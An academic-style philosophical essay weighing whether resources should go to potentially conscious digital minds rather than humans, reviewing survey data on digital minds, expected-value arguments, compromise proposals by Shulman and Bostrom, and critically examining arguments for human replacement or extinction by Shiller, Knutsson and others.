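For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Participants gave probabilities and explained their reasoning. Caviola and Saad defined a "digital mind" as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

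| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% | 86% |
| Will anyone ever create them? | 73% | 71% |
| Will they exist by 2030? | 20% | 26% |
| Will they exist by 2050? | 50% | 49% |
| Could a computer without experience have welfare? | 10% | 20% |
| What share of digital welfare will come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity? | 7.5% | 23% |

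Caviola and Saad warn that people who consider digital minds likely or important were probably more willing to take part in their survey. The results also depend on the mix of experts, since the median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040 was about 50% among researchers on digital minds but 15% among the seven forecasters.

The choice between worlds depends on the probability that the systems actually filling the digital-only world would be conscious, and none of these figures measures that. The 90% is the chance that some possible computer system could be conscious. The probability we need might be high for detailed brain emulations and much lower for an AI that engineers designed only to be useful.

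For the last row, Caviola and Saad asked about the welfare capacity of individuals in the first ten years after someone creates a digital mind, so the answers aren't evidence that *k* is low. A billion digital minds that were no happier than humans, but cost 1/120 as much to run, would not count in this row, although *k* would be 120. Participants' median estimates also suggest that within five years of the first digital mind, the collective welfare capacity of all digital minds could equal that of a billion humans.

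### Lives that go badly

Digital minds could also be conscious and miserable. Caviola and Saad asked participants to rate the expected net welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median was 5 and the mean 4.4, but 20% of those who answered expected net welfare to be negative.

The optimists thought developers might design digital minds to be happy, that happy ones might work or sell better, and that digital minds might be able to alter themselves to avoid suffering. The pessimists thought developers would aim for usefulness instead of welfare, that training might be painful, and that people who didn't believe in digital consciousness would mistreat digital minds. Chandaria and colleagues cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that copying digital minds and running them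 at high speed could produce suffering on an unprecedented scale.

These answers concern the first decade of digital minds, when companies will probably make most of them for profit. A civilisation that deliberately filled the world with super-beneficiaries would have different aims, so its digital minds would probably have better lives. But it would rely on its designers to know what those minds felt.

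### How small a chance is enough?

Let *p* be the chance that digital minds have welfare, and assume for now that their lives are good if they do. Suppose a unit of resources yields 1 unit of well-being in humans and, if digital minds have welfare, *k* units in them. The expected yield in digital minds is then *p* × *k*, so someone who wants to maximise expected total well-being should favour digital minds whenever *p* × *k* is greater than 1.

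Suppose digital minds, if they have welfare at all, get *k* times as much well-being as humans from each unit of resources. If *k* is 1,000, their expected well-being per unit is higher than humans' whenever the chance that they have welfare is above 0.1%. A sceptic who puts that chance at 1% should still expect them to get ten times as much as humans. If *k* is 120, the chance has to exceed about 0.8%, and if *k* is only 2, as it might be with current chips, it has to exceed 50%. Doubt about consciousness is therefore a reason to include humans only if the doubt is extreme or *k* is small.

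Doubt about whether digital minds would suffer matters much more than doubt about whether they feel anything, because it can make their expected value negative instead of just reducing it. Suppose *p* is 90% and that, if digital minds have welfare, there is an 80% chance that their lives are good and a 20% chance that they are bad. If good and bad lives are equally intense, the expected yield at *k* = 1,000 is 0.9 × (800 − 200), or 540. If the bad lives are four times as intense as the good ones, the expected yield is zero. If they are any worse than that, it is negative, and a higher *k* makes it more so.

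This affects what a civilisation should try to learn before it commits itself. Suppose it has 100 units of resources, *k* is 1,000, and there is a 70% chance that digital lives are good, a 20% chance that they are bad to the same degree, and a 10% chance that they contain no welfare. Creating the digital-only world without further research has an expected value of 70,000 − 20,000 = 50,000. Finding out only whether digital minds have welfare would raise this by 10, because the civilisation could create 100 happy humans instead if they had none. Finding out whether digital lives would be good would raise it by about 20,000. A total utilitarian should therefore worry much more about creating digital minds with bad lives than about creating ones with no welfare.

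### Why maximising never gives a mixture

It might seem natural to divide resources in proportion to our confidence, perhaps giving humans 10% if we are 90% sure that digital minds have welfare. Maximising expected well-being never favours this. If humans get *x* of the 100 units, the expected total is

*x* + *pk*(100 − *x*).

Each unit moved from humans to digital minds changes the expected value by the same amount, *pk* − 1, so if moving one unit is an improvement, moving all of them is too. With *p* at 90%, the digital-only world has an expected value of 90,000, and each unit given to humans lowers it by 899. A mixture is never better than both extremes, and it ties with them only if *pk* is exactly 1.

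A risk-averse person might want some insurance against a world with no welfare. One way to represent this is to maximise the expected value of a concave function of total well-being, such as its square root or logarithm. A small amount of well-being in an otherwise empty world then counts for a lot. The table shows the humans' share of resources in the best mixture when *k* is 1,000, again assuming that digital lives are good if they contain any welfare.

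| Chance that digital minds have welfare | No risk aversion | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0.00001% | 1% |
| 90% | 0 | 0.001% | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10% | 0 | 7.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 0 | 91% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If we maximize the expected square root of total well-being and assume a 90% chance that digital minds are conscious, humans get about 1/80,000 of the resources. If digital minds turn out not to be conscious, total well-being is then about 0.0012 units, instead of the 100 that humans could have had. This allocation gives very little protection against that outcome because each unit of human well-being probably means giving up a thousand units of digital well-being.

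If we use the logarithm of welfare, humans get a share roughly equal to the probability that digital minds are not conscious, almost regardless of *k*. This is because the logarithm treats a world with no welfare as infinitely bad, but few people are that averse to risk.

Even the smaller share can disappear if the total includes past lives. Suppose past humans had more than 0.0012 units of well-being, on the scale where future humans could have 100. With the square root and *p* at 90%, future humans then get nothing, because past well-being already keeps the total well above zero. Risk aversion therefore supports a share for humans only if the total leaves out the past or if humanity's past is tiny compared with its possible future.

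Keeping humans as insurance also becomes less useful as doubts about digital minds disappear. If everyone became certain that digital minds were happy, no calculation in the table would favour keeping any humans.

### Small probabilities and large numbers

Many people will distrust any argument that would replace humanity on a 0.2% chance. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on the moral standing of animals and AI, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) show how widely the same reasoning applies. They note that there are about 10^19 insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, insects together have over a thousand times humanity's capacity. Even if the chance of this is only 10%, a panel that represented each species in proportion to its expected sentience would have about a hundred members representing insects for every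 one representing humans.

They also imagine humans living modestly as janitors on a planet covered with server farms, which have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AIs. The expected number of blissful minds is a trillion, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. But there is a 99% chance that the machines feel nothing.

Being cautious does not settle the choice. Jonathan Birch argues that we usually do more harm by treating sentient beings as if they felt nothing than by making the opposite mistake. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that the cautious choice depends on which mistake we most want to avoid. Birch's argument is strongest when precautions require little sacrifice, such as killing crabs in a less painful way. In the choice between the three worlds, wrongly attributing sentience to machines could leave us with a world that has no sentient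 beings.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong take no position on whether we should accept these conclusions or reject the principles that lead to them. Rejecting the principles by ignoring small probabilities altogether would mean ignoring a 1% chance of torturing a trillion minds. A more limited objection is that our probabilities aren't precise enough for the calculation. Nobody can tell a 0.05% chance of machine consciousness from a 0.2% chance, yet at *k* = 1,000 the first implies that humans should get everything and the second that they should get nothing.

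Uncertainty about *k* can also make the choice depend on which kind of mind we use as the unit of measurement. Suppose we think it equally likely that a unit of resources does 1,000 times as much good in digital minds as in humans, or only a thousandth as much. If we fix the human yield at 1, the expected digital yield is about 500, so digital minds should get everything. If we fix the digital yield at 1 instead, the expected human yield is about 500, so humans should get everything. Philosophers call this a two-envelope problem. It is less serious if we are unsure only about hardware costs, because we can reasonably hold human welfare fixed, but much more serious if we don't know how to compare one kind of mind's happiness with another's.

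### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that we may not have to bet everything on one answer. They compare three policies:

- A: humans get all resources
- B: super-beneficiaries get all resources
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

On the total view, C is about 99.99% as good as B. They think it may be at least 90% as desirable as A from an ordinary human point of view, because such a civilisation would be so rich.

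C is most clearly attractive when nobody knows who will control the future. Suppose supporters of A and supporters of B each have a 50% chance of getting their way. On the total view, this gamble is worth about 50% as much as B, while C is worth about 99.99% as much. To someone who cares only about humans, the gamble is worth 50% as much as A, and C is worth about 90% as much. Supporters of B should therefore refuse the compromise only if their chance of winning is above 99.99%, and supporters of A only if theirs is above 90%. Both conditions can't hold at once, because the two chances can't add up to more than 100%. Shulman and Bostrom mention several reasons to prefer C in advance, including the risk of moral error, respect for different moral views and the advantages of avoiding conflict.

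They would add strong measures against creating extremely miserable minds. Humans can flourish without such minds, and total utilitarians have an especially strong reason not to create them, so both sides could agree to these measures even if humans ended up somewhat worse off.

Bostrom makes a more lopsided proposal in *Superintelligence*. If morality favours turning the whole accessible universe into matter that produces as much pleasure as possible, he suggests doing so everywhere except in one small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could live and develop. This would still leave about a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. He is inclined to prefer this arrangement even if converting the preserve too would be morally better.

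### Is the loss really small?

A total utilitarian has no obvious reason to care about fractions rather than absolute numbers. Bostrom estimates that an interstellar civilisation could support 10^52 simulated lives, so 0.01% of its resources could support 10^48. If the estimate is for the whole accessible universe, one galaxy in a hundred billion could support 10^41. Someone who thinks that losing eight billion happy lives would be a catastrophe can hardly dismiss the loss of 10^41 on the grounds that many more will exist elsewhere.

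But the size of the stakes is also a reason to compromise. If insisting on B raised the chance of losing the whole future by more than about 0.01 percentage points, the expected loss would be greater than the loss from choosing C. A total utilitarian can therefore accept C as the safest way to get nearly all the value. She would still think B was the better outcome, and would choose it if she could get it safely.

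The estimate for humans is also uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom offer their 90% as a rough judgement, and it depends on what people want from the future. Someone who wants comfort, health and a long life could have all of it with 0.01%, but someone who wants humanity to govern itself or settle the galaxy might think C gives up most of what matters.

The estimate also depends on when the policy begins. Today, 0.01% of the world's electricity would give each person about 0.04 watts, roughly enough for a small indicator light. A civilisation would need about 10,000 times as much electricity as ours before a 0.01% share could supply eight billion people at today's level. Until then, C could kill nearly everyone. A workable version would probably guarantee humans a minimum amount of resources and apply the percentage only once the civilisation was rich enough.

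### Moral uncertainty

The compromise may also appeal to one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She might, for example, give the total view a 60% chance and a view centred on existing humans a 40% chance. Philosophers disagree about how she should decide.

The simplest approach is for her to act on the theory she considers most likely. She would then choose B, and her 40% confidence in the other view would not affect her choice.

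She could instead weight each theory's verdict by her confidence in that theory, but this requires a common scale. Suppose she scores each policy as a percentage of what is best under each theory.

| View | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.1 | 100 | 99.99 |
| Human-centred | 100 | 0 | 90 |

C then has the highest expected score as long as her confidence in the total view is between about 9% and 99.99%, because it is a compromise that does well on both views.

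The result changes if the scores are amounts of well-being instead of percentages. Suppose the total view scores B at 100,000 units and C about 10 units lower, while the human-centred view still scores the policies at 100, 0 and 90. C now beats B only if her confidence in the total view is below 90%. If the civilisation has a hundred times the resources, the total view scores C about 1,000 units below B, but the human-centred scores stay the same because humans are already rich. For C to win, her confidence must then be below about 8%. With a million times the original resources, it must be below about 0.001%.

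Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017) that as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value pushes us towards what the total view and critical-level views favour, even if we think those views are probably false. In this example, with enough lives at stake, a small amount of confidence in the total view would lead us to leave humans with nothing.

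Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling moral uncertainty have this result, but find it more plausible that we should set aside something for existing humans even if we think it would probably be better not to. One way to support this is to imagine advocates of each theory bargaining, with influence in proportion to our confidence in the theory. Advocates of the total view would care far more about 99.99% of the resources than about the remaining 0.01%, and advocates of the human-centred view would get most of what they want from that 0.01%, so both would gain from a trade.

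Bargaining and percentage scores favour C because they limit how much influence a theory can gain from enormous stakes. This limit seems sensible, since without it the theory with the most extravagant claims tends to win, but it is hard to justify without appealing to the results. A total utilitarian could object that if her theory is true, far more is at stake, and percentage scores hide this.

### Keeping the bargain

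C is most attractive before anyone knows who will be in charge. Once one side has control, it no longer needs insurance against losing, and it could gain by taking the other's share. Shulman and Bostrom think this problem is harder than describing a future in which both sides do well.

Humans would have to keep their share even though digital minds vastly outnumbered and outpaced them. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept happening at their historical rate, but on a digital timescale, humans would have to live through an implausible number of them. If human societies have one such upheaval a century, a digital society running 1,000 times faster would have ten a year, or 800 in an 80-year human life. Even with a 99% chance of keeping their property through each one, humans would have only about a 0.03% chance of keeping it for all 80 years.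 For an agreement to last, society would therefore have to be far more stable than any humans have managed so far.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same. To test whether enforcing the arrangement would be fair, they ask whether we would accept the same rules for humans in similar circumstances. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably limit how many they could have, so we could limit the copying of digital minds too. They also compare the human share with the support societies give to minorities with expensive needs, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

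The comparison with a royal family makes it seem permissible to reserve a share of resources for humans. It is less helpful against someone who thinks that every unit of resources humans keep could have created a thousand times as much happiness, since she may object to the royal family's share for the same reason.

### Designing minds to agree

Protecting human property by deciding in advance what digital minds will want may seem suspicious. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered a child to be obedient, even if the child grew up happy to obey. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between the cases. A child has a natural starting point that parents could leave alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper desires that conflict with her obedience, while a digital mind could have more unified desires,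 or a mild concern for humans that rarely conflicted with its other aims.

These differences make the design less objectionable, but they don't make the digital minds' agreement count for much. If designers can choose what a mind wants, they could get it to agree to almost anything, including giving humans all the resources and working for them in misery. Its agreement may help keep the arrangement stable, but we need some other reason to think the arrangement is fair.

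In their later work, Bostrom and Shulman accept that consent does not reliably protect AIs, especially when someone has engineered it. They say we should try not to create minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation. They don't think designing an AI's motives is generally wrong, and they recommend creating minds whose preferences do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population. Under these conditions, C looks much better than a society of contented servants, because the digital minds would have good lives and nearly all the resources.

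Who chooses the terms is still a problem. Bostrom and Shulman warn that when someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either regulate the creation of such minds or give up one person, one vote. A majority designed to protect human property would be an example. The humans who designed it would also have an obvious interest in asking for more than 0.01%, and the digital minds they created would probably agree.

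## If a digital-only world would be better, ought we to bring it about?

To conclude that humans should make way for digital minds, it is not enough to show that a digital-only world would be better. We also need a premise about what we owe the future. Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, offers one. In outline, his argument is this:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness.
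2. They will be able to leave out much of what makes human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy. Artificial beings could therefore have much better lives than humans.
3. Resources are limited, and the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive would do more good if artificial beings had them.
4. If people can give future generations much better lives at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if different individuals will exist as a result.
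5. Humans could give way to artificial beings at a comparatively low cost to the people already alive.
6. So once such beings are possible, we should engineer humanity's extinction and give them the resources.

Shiller mostly takes the first two premises for granted. He calls the fourth the Future Beneficence Principle and the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. In a footnote, he adds that a stronger thesis is about as plausible, namely that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth for the same purpose, which would also end the suffering of wild animals.

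He has a peaceful transition in mind. He doesn't want anyone to force it on unwilling people, and nobody would have to commit suicide. The last human generation could have artificial children instead of human ones, or each human generation could be much smaller than the one before. He leaves open whether it would be wrong to refuse, and says only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do.

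The main harm he considers is that the last humans might feel despair or loneliness. He thinks they need not, because they would have each other and their artificial children for company. He says little about people who badly want human children, who could be harmed much more.

### From not harming the future to improving it

Shiller defends the fourth premise by comparing it with a principle many people already accept, that we should not raise our own welfare if doing so lowers the welfare of future generations by far more, even if our choice changes who those generations are. Otherwise, we could cite the non-identity problem to excuse global warming.

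The natural way to accept this principle without the other is to say that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. Shiller replies that when our choices determine who exists, they rarely make any particular future person worse off, so a duty not to harm future people must be a duty not to choose a lower level of well-being over a higher one. People also choose the lower level when they have human children but could have created happier artificial ones.

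We could instead measure harm against the course history is on. By that measure, pollution would make the future worse than it was going to be, but continuing to have human children would not. Shiller doubts that history has such a course when so much depends on our choices. That doubt seems hasty, since people have always had human children, and continuing to do so is a very clear default.

He also points out that most policies have both good and bad effects on the distant future. If only the bad effects counted, we would have to reject policies that were excellent overall. This shows that benefits must be able to outweigh harms, but they could do that without giving us a strong reason to produce them whenever we can. The lives a vaccine saves can justify a few rare injuries, for example, even if nobody had a duty to develop the vaccine.

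The phrase "comparatively low cost" is also ambiguous. If it means low compared with the benefits, almost any sacrifice qualifies. Even the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive would be a tiny loss compared with the 10^52 lives that Bostrom thinks an interstellar civilisation could support. Shiller doesn't intend this, since he says that humanity must be able to die out in relative comfort, so his principle needs a limit on sacrifice that doesn't rise with the benefits.

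### Objections that Shiller answers

Some philosophers think imperfection makes our lives better, perhaps because achievements are worth more when we might have failed. Shiller accepts that obstacles can be valuable, but replies that designers could include them, even by giving artificial beings gambling problems or neurotic insecurities about love. Parents, however, don't teach their children to be bad with money so that they will appreciate financial stability later, and it would be surprising if humans happened to have exactly the right amount of misery.

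Others would prefer to improve humans, but Shiller, like Shulman and Bostrom, expects that building good lives from scratch would be easier. He adds that even perfected humans would need food, farmland and space.

Finally, someone might want to keep humans for diversity. Shiller replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings just to add variety. He allows that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. This is a significant concession, because even a few thousand humans would make the world a mixed one, and his argument would then be about how few humans there should be.

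*Why Should We Become Posthuman* (Vaccari 2019) criticises the related argument that we should become posthuman because posthumans would be better off. Vaccari thinks this argument needs a universal basis for judging what is valuable and that attempts to provide one fail. The objection is strongest against people who promise goods that humans can't understand. It is weaker against Shiller, who mostly has familiar goods in mind, such as love, joy, health and the beauty of mathematics.

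Shiller's argument also seems to conflict with a source he relies on. *On becoming extinct* (Lenman 2002) argues that, from an impersonal point of view, it does not matter when humanity disappears. Yet Shiller says that we have more reason to replace ourselves if the result would be a perpetual utopia, because the benefits would keep accumulating. If it makes no impersonal difference how long humanity lasts, it is hard to see why a longer utopia would be better than a shorter one.

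### Killing and replacing everyone

In Shiller's proposal, the last humans live out their lives. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, considers cases in which they are killed. In one, "Suboptimal Earth", someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines. The future would then contain more total well-being, though perhaps only slightly more. According to the traditional utilitarianism that Knutsson discusses, an act is right if and only if it results in at least as much total well-being as any other available act, so the killing and replacement would be right if no other available act would result in more.

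Suppose that the people now alive and all their descendants would have a trillion units of well-being in total, while their replacements would have a trillion and one. If these are the only options, killing everyone is required, not just permitted. The calculation already includes the years that the victims lose. Knutsson also describes "Suboptimal Paradise", in which the existing world contains no suffering, so nobody could defend the killing as mercy.

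Knutsson uses these cases to defend negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. Since the 1950s, critics have objected that this view would make it right to destroy the world. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarians have a version of the same problem. He doubts that positive well-being exists, but the Suboptimal Earth case doesn't depend on that doubt, because it tests a theory that gives happiness full weight.

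### Which utilitarian replies survive?

Utilitarians can reply that killing everyone would almost never have the best results in practice. Knutsson gives several reasons this might be true. Utilitarians usually achieve more by compromising with people who have other values. A plan to replace humanity using advanced AI could fail, or even create vast suffering. A utilitarian might also treat her own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere in a very large universe will do, in which case killing everyone would be a bad sign. Knutsson finds it plausible that utilitarians should take a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI. But he thinks someone could argue that killing everyone might be the best option for a future agent who is confident enough in an AI's values.

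The reply also makes the wrongness of the killing depend on very small probabilities. If 10^52 lives are at stake, raising the chance of getting them by one part in 10^40 adds a trillion lives in expectation, 125 times the 8 billion that the killing would end. If the killing instead lowered the chance by the same amount, it would be wrong mainly because of the trillion expected lives lost, and the deaths of the 8 billion victims would hardly affect the answer in either case.

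Another reply is that utilitarians should not go through life calculating whether to kill people, because they will usually do more good if they develop firm dispositions against it. Knutsson objects that killing everyone could still be right by the utilitarian standard, even if someone with the best dispositions would never do it. The best dispositions may also vary from person to person. If killing everyone were right, it might be best for some president, dictator or corporate leader to be prepared to do it.

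Rule utilitarians can go further, because they judge acts by whether the best general rules allow them. A rule against killing people to replace them would do a lot of good, so they can say the killing is wrong. But they then have to explain why the best rule has no exception for cases where breaking it would certainly do more good.

To see which replies still hold in an idealized case, suppose the killer is certain to succeed, the deaths are painless and unexpected, nobody is left to grieve or retaliate, and the replacements are certain to have more well-being.

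| Reply | What is left of it in the clean case |
|---|---|
| The killing would have bad effects in practice | Nothing, because the case excludes those effects |
| Good utilitarians would have dispositions against it | A criticism of the killer's character, but not of the act |
| Utilitarians should commit themselves in advance never to do it | A reason to have made the commitment, but not a reason to keep it |
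| The best general rules forbid it | A reason to call the act wrong, for those who give up judging each act by its results |
| The killing would be right | Everything |

An act utilitarian therefore has to accept the conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian whom Knutsson quotes, writes warmly about humans giving way to happier successors and imagines a night sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may be thinking of a peaceful, gradual replacement. If so, his view is much easier to share, but it doesn't defend killing.

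Knutsson also argues that killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to kill other people. Killing people so that happier ones can exist does not prevent anything comparable. A utilitarian could say that we shouldn't trust our horror, because it comes from a world in which killing always has bad side effects. That is fair, but it also casts doubt on whatever intuitions lead us to rank whole worlds by adding up well-being.

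### What turns "better" into "ought"?

Maximising consequentialists think we ought to bring about the best world we can reach. If that world is digital-only, they need no separate argument to get from "better" to "ought".

Maximisers would have to go further than Shiller wants to. Suppose that 8 billion people each have half their lives left, and that the resources they will use would produce 1,000 times as much well-being in digital minds. Letting everyone live out their lives would then forgo about 4 trillion human lifetimes' worth of well-being. A maximiser who could kill everyone cleanly would have to regard Shiller's gradual transition as a terrible waste.

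Other moral theories can deny that we ought to bring about a digital-only world even if it would be better. Many hold that people have rights against being killed or robbed, however good the results would be. Many also allow people to favour themselves and their families over strangers who would benefit more, or limit how much morality can require anyone to give up. These principles count much more strongly against some ways of replacing humanity than against others.

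| How humans disappear | What existing people lose | Do rights rule it out? | May people refuse to take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone kills everyone | The rest of their lives | Yes | Yes |
| A government sterilises everyone | The children they would have had | Yes | Yes |
| A government pays people to have artificial children instead | Little, unless refusing becomes very costly | Probably not | Yes |
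| Everyone freely decides not to have human children | Little, if they don't want any | No | Yes |

Being permitted to refuse is not in itself a reason to refuse. Someone who gives most of her money to people who need it more does more than she has to, and we usually admire her for it. If the digital-only world is better, we might likewise admire a generation that freely chose to have no children and leave the future to digital minds. It would violate no one's rights, since it would not harm anyone against their will, and the humans it chose not to create would never exist to be wronged.

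Rights and permissions therefore protect humanity only as long as enough people want it to continue. To show that ending humanity voluntarily would be a mistake, we would have to challenge the ranking of worlds or find some other reason for humans to exist.

### Choosing not to have human children

For an individual couple, Shiller's argument is close to the principle of procreative beneficence, which the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed for medical choices about human reproduction. Under this principle, parents should choose the child they expect to have the best life, out of the children they could have. If artificial children count as children they could have, and would have better lives than human children, the principle implies that parents should prefer them.

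In *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, Balistreri (2024) agrees that this follows but rejects the principle as too demanding. He argues that parents' interests matter too, and that parents who feel they have sacrificed their whole lives for a child may take worse care of it. He prefers a principle of parental responsibility, which requires only that parents try to make sure their child has a good life. Parents could meet that standard by having human children, even if artificial ones would be happier.

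This is a good reply to anyone who says that couples have a duty to choose artificial children, but Shiller doesn't insist on such a duty. He could agree that it is permissible to have human children and still think it would be better if people didn't.

Balistreri also notes that parental responsibility could eventually count against having human children. If artificial people took the most important positions in society, humans might be so marginalised that their children could no longer expect good lives. He considers letting humans live apart, in reserves on Earth or on other planets, but worries that they would lose the benefits of working with machines.

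In that situation, couples might decide against having human children, but only because artificial people had already made human prospects worse. The same could happen if competition for land and energy made human children unaffordable. Nobody would have forced these couples, but it would be misleading to call the end of humanity their free choice.

A truly voluntary transition would be slow and might never finish. If each generation were half the size of the one before, 8 billion people would take 33 generations, or about 1,000 years, to dwindle to one. Roughly 8 billion more humans would live in the meantime. And if just 1% of people ignored Shiller's argument and their numbers doubled every generation, they would number over 8 billion after seven generations. Completing the extinction would then require stopping them by force, which Shiller's argument does not justify.

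### Agar's reason for not creating posthumans

Humans could avoid much of this problem by never creating beings who would compete with them. Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 against creating posthumans because their moral claims might override ours. His argument is most interesting if those claims would be justified, since humans would then be refusing to create beings because they would owe those beings too much.

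Whether this is simple self-interest depends on whether anyone has a complaint. A rich country that turns away refugees to avoid sharing its wealth fails existing people who need help, whereas a couple who decide against a fifth child because their other four would go short fail nobody in this way. Agar's argument resembles the couple's reasoning if beings who never exist have no claim to be created. A total utilitarian would reply that the lost happiness makes the world worse even if nobody can complain about it, so the argument will persuade only people who are already fairly neutral about creating happy beings.

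The couple are thinking of their children as well as themselves. Similarly, a laboratory that created super-beneficiaries would impose obligations on billions of people who had no say in the decision. A researcher who refused, for those people's sake, to take part would not be acting out of self-interest.

The same reasoning would apply to a society of digital minds, which could have reason not to create still more efficient beings, whose claims would override its own. This suggests that Agar's argument need not rest on a bias towards our species. The argument supports protecting whoever already exists, whether or not they are human.

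The objection that digital minds would override existing people's claims has little force against Shiller's proposal. If the last humans keep everything they need, their artificial successors do not override their claims, and no later humans will exist to be made worse off. The objection is also weaker if digital minds would accept a share of resources that left humans well off. It is strongest against creating super-beneficiaries who would take what existing people need.

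### Successors as a last resort

Someone can want humanity to have artificial successors without wanting it to end. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent our extinction. But they think we should also plan in case climate change or an incurable virus makes extinction unavoidable. Humanoid robots that use machine learning to imitate the best human characteristics could then carry on in our place.

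If humans are going to die out anyway, the alternative to creating artificial successors is a world with neither humans nor successors. We can therefore favour creating successors without thinking they should replace humans who could have survived.

In his commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) worries that the effort to create AI successors would be better spent on preventing extinction. He accepts that some insurance may be wise, but doubts that successors without consciousness would be worth much. He thinks few of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even if we could write brilliantly or play superb chess without being aware of it. In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) reply that we can work on preventing extinction and on successors at the same time. They add that they don't want anyone to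 create successors to hasten our extinction just because we are imperfect.

Another commentator, Walter Glannon, asks whether creating such successors could produce any value. *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) replies that even non-sentient successors could be useful as witnesses to what humans did, and might find ways to create conscious machines or new conscious life. Bearing witness seems to have little value if nobody will ever be aware of it, so most of the value probably depends on whether the successors would bring consciousness back.

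Lavazza and Vilaça also agree with Glannon that machine learning can't guarantee successors much better than us, because people disagree about which human characteristics are best and because the successors would behave unpredictably as they interacted with each other and with a changed environment. This is a problem for Shiller's second premise, that it will be comparatively easy to create artificial beings without our vices. If he is wrong, humans might step aside for beings no better than themselves.

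Arguments that defend humanity by appealing to the good in future lives can lead back to Shiller's conclusion. Lavazza and Vilaça describe a dispute between the philosophers Kraut and Murphy about whether we should perpetuate humanity indefinitely. Kraut says we should, because of the great benefits that human lives could bring. Murphy replies that the same concern for benefits could justify human extinction, if our descendants would live better by moving away from human nature.

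Lavazza and Vilaça face a similar difficulty. They think humans could transfer their value to successors who are conscious or rational. If that is possible after a catastrophe, it is unclear why we should wait for one, especially if the successors would have better lives than ours. They answer that human life is full of value, but Shiller can agree, since he claims only that artificial lives could contain more.

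## Are there reasons to keep humans that do not come from welfare?

Shiller compares how much good human and artificial lives would contain. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), by contrast, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with more valuable ones, in *Rescuing conservatism*. If he is right, we could have a reason not to let digital minds replace us even if they would have far more well-being than humans.

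### Caring about a thing and not just its value

Cohen thinks we can value something as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. To illustrate the first, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagine that Michelangelo's *David* is made of a unique material, which he could reuse to carve an even more beautiful Eve. On Cohen's view, we should keep *David* even if everyone agrees that Eve would be better, because destroying it would treat it as a mere container for beauty. Their example of the second is a woman who would not swap her wedding dress for a finer one.

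People seem a clearer case than sculptures. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias* (2015), says that Job has reason to regret the replacement. He applies the same idea to cultures and institutions, such as Byzantine culture and the University of Oxford, and it could plausibly apply to humanity too.

A critic may suspect that we favour humans only because humans already exist. If digital minds had come first, hardly anyone would want to replace them with humans who got a thousandth of the well-being from the same resources. Cohen could agree, because his principle would have given those digital minds a reason to preserve their own world. Bostrom and Toby Ord raise a similar suspicion about people who want human intelligence to be neither higher nor lower than it is. Nebel replies that a preference for the status quo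 can be rational when change would destroy something valuable, such as an existing way of life, though other reasons may outweigh that preference.

### Can it outweigh a thousandfold gain?

Cohen did not think the bias was absolute. If the replacement is good enough, we may make it, but we should still lament what we lose. Bader (2013), reviewing the book that contains Cohen's essay, writes the condition for replacing *x* with *y* as

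*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*),

where Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* has because it already exists.

In Hong's example, ten super-beneficiaries with a total of 1,000 units of well-being replace a human with 1 unit. The bias prevents this only if the human's extra weight is at least 999. A collector who gave a painting that much extra weight, relative to its beauty, would refuse to exchange it for 900 new paintings that were just as good. Few conservatives seem to want anything so strong. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) defines conservatism as a reason to preserve things even when a "(somewhat)" more valuable replacement is possible. The victim's rights can explain why most people think it would be wrong to kill someone for a thousandfold gain, but a peaceful replacement violates no rights.

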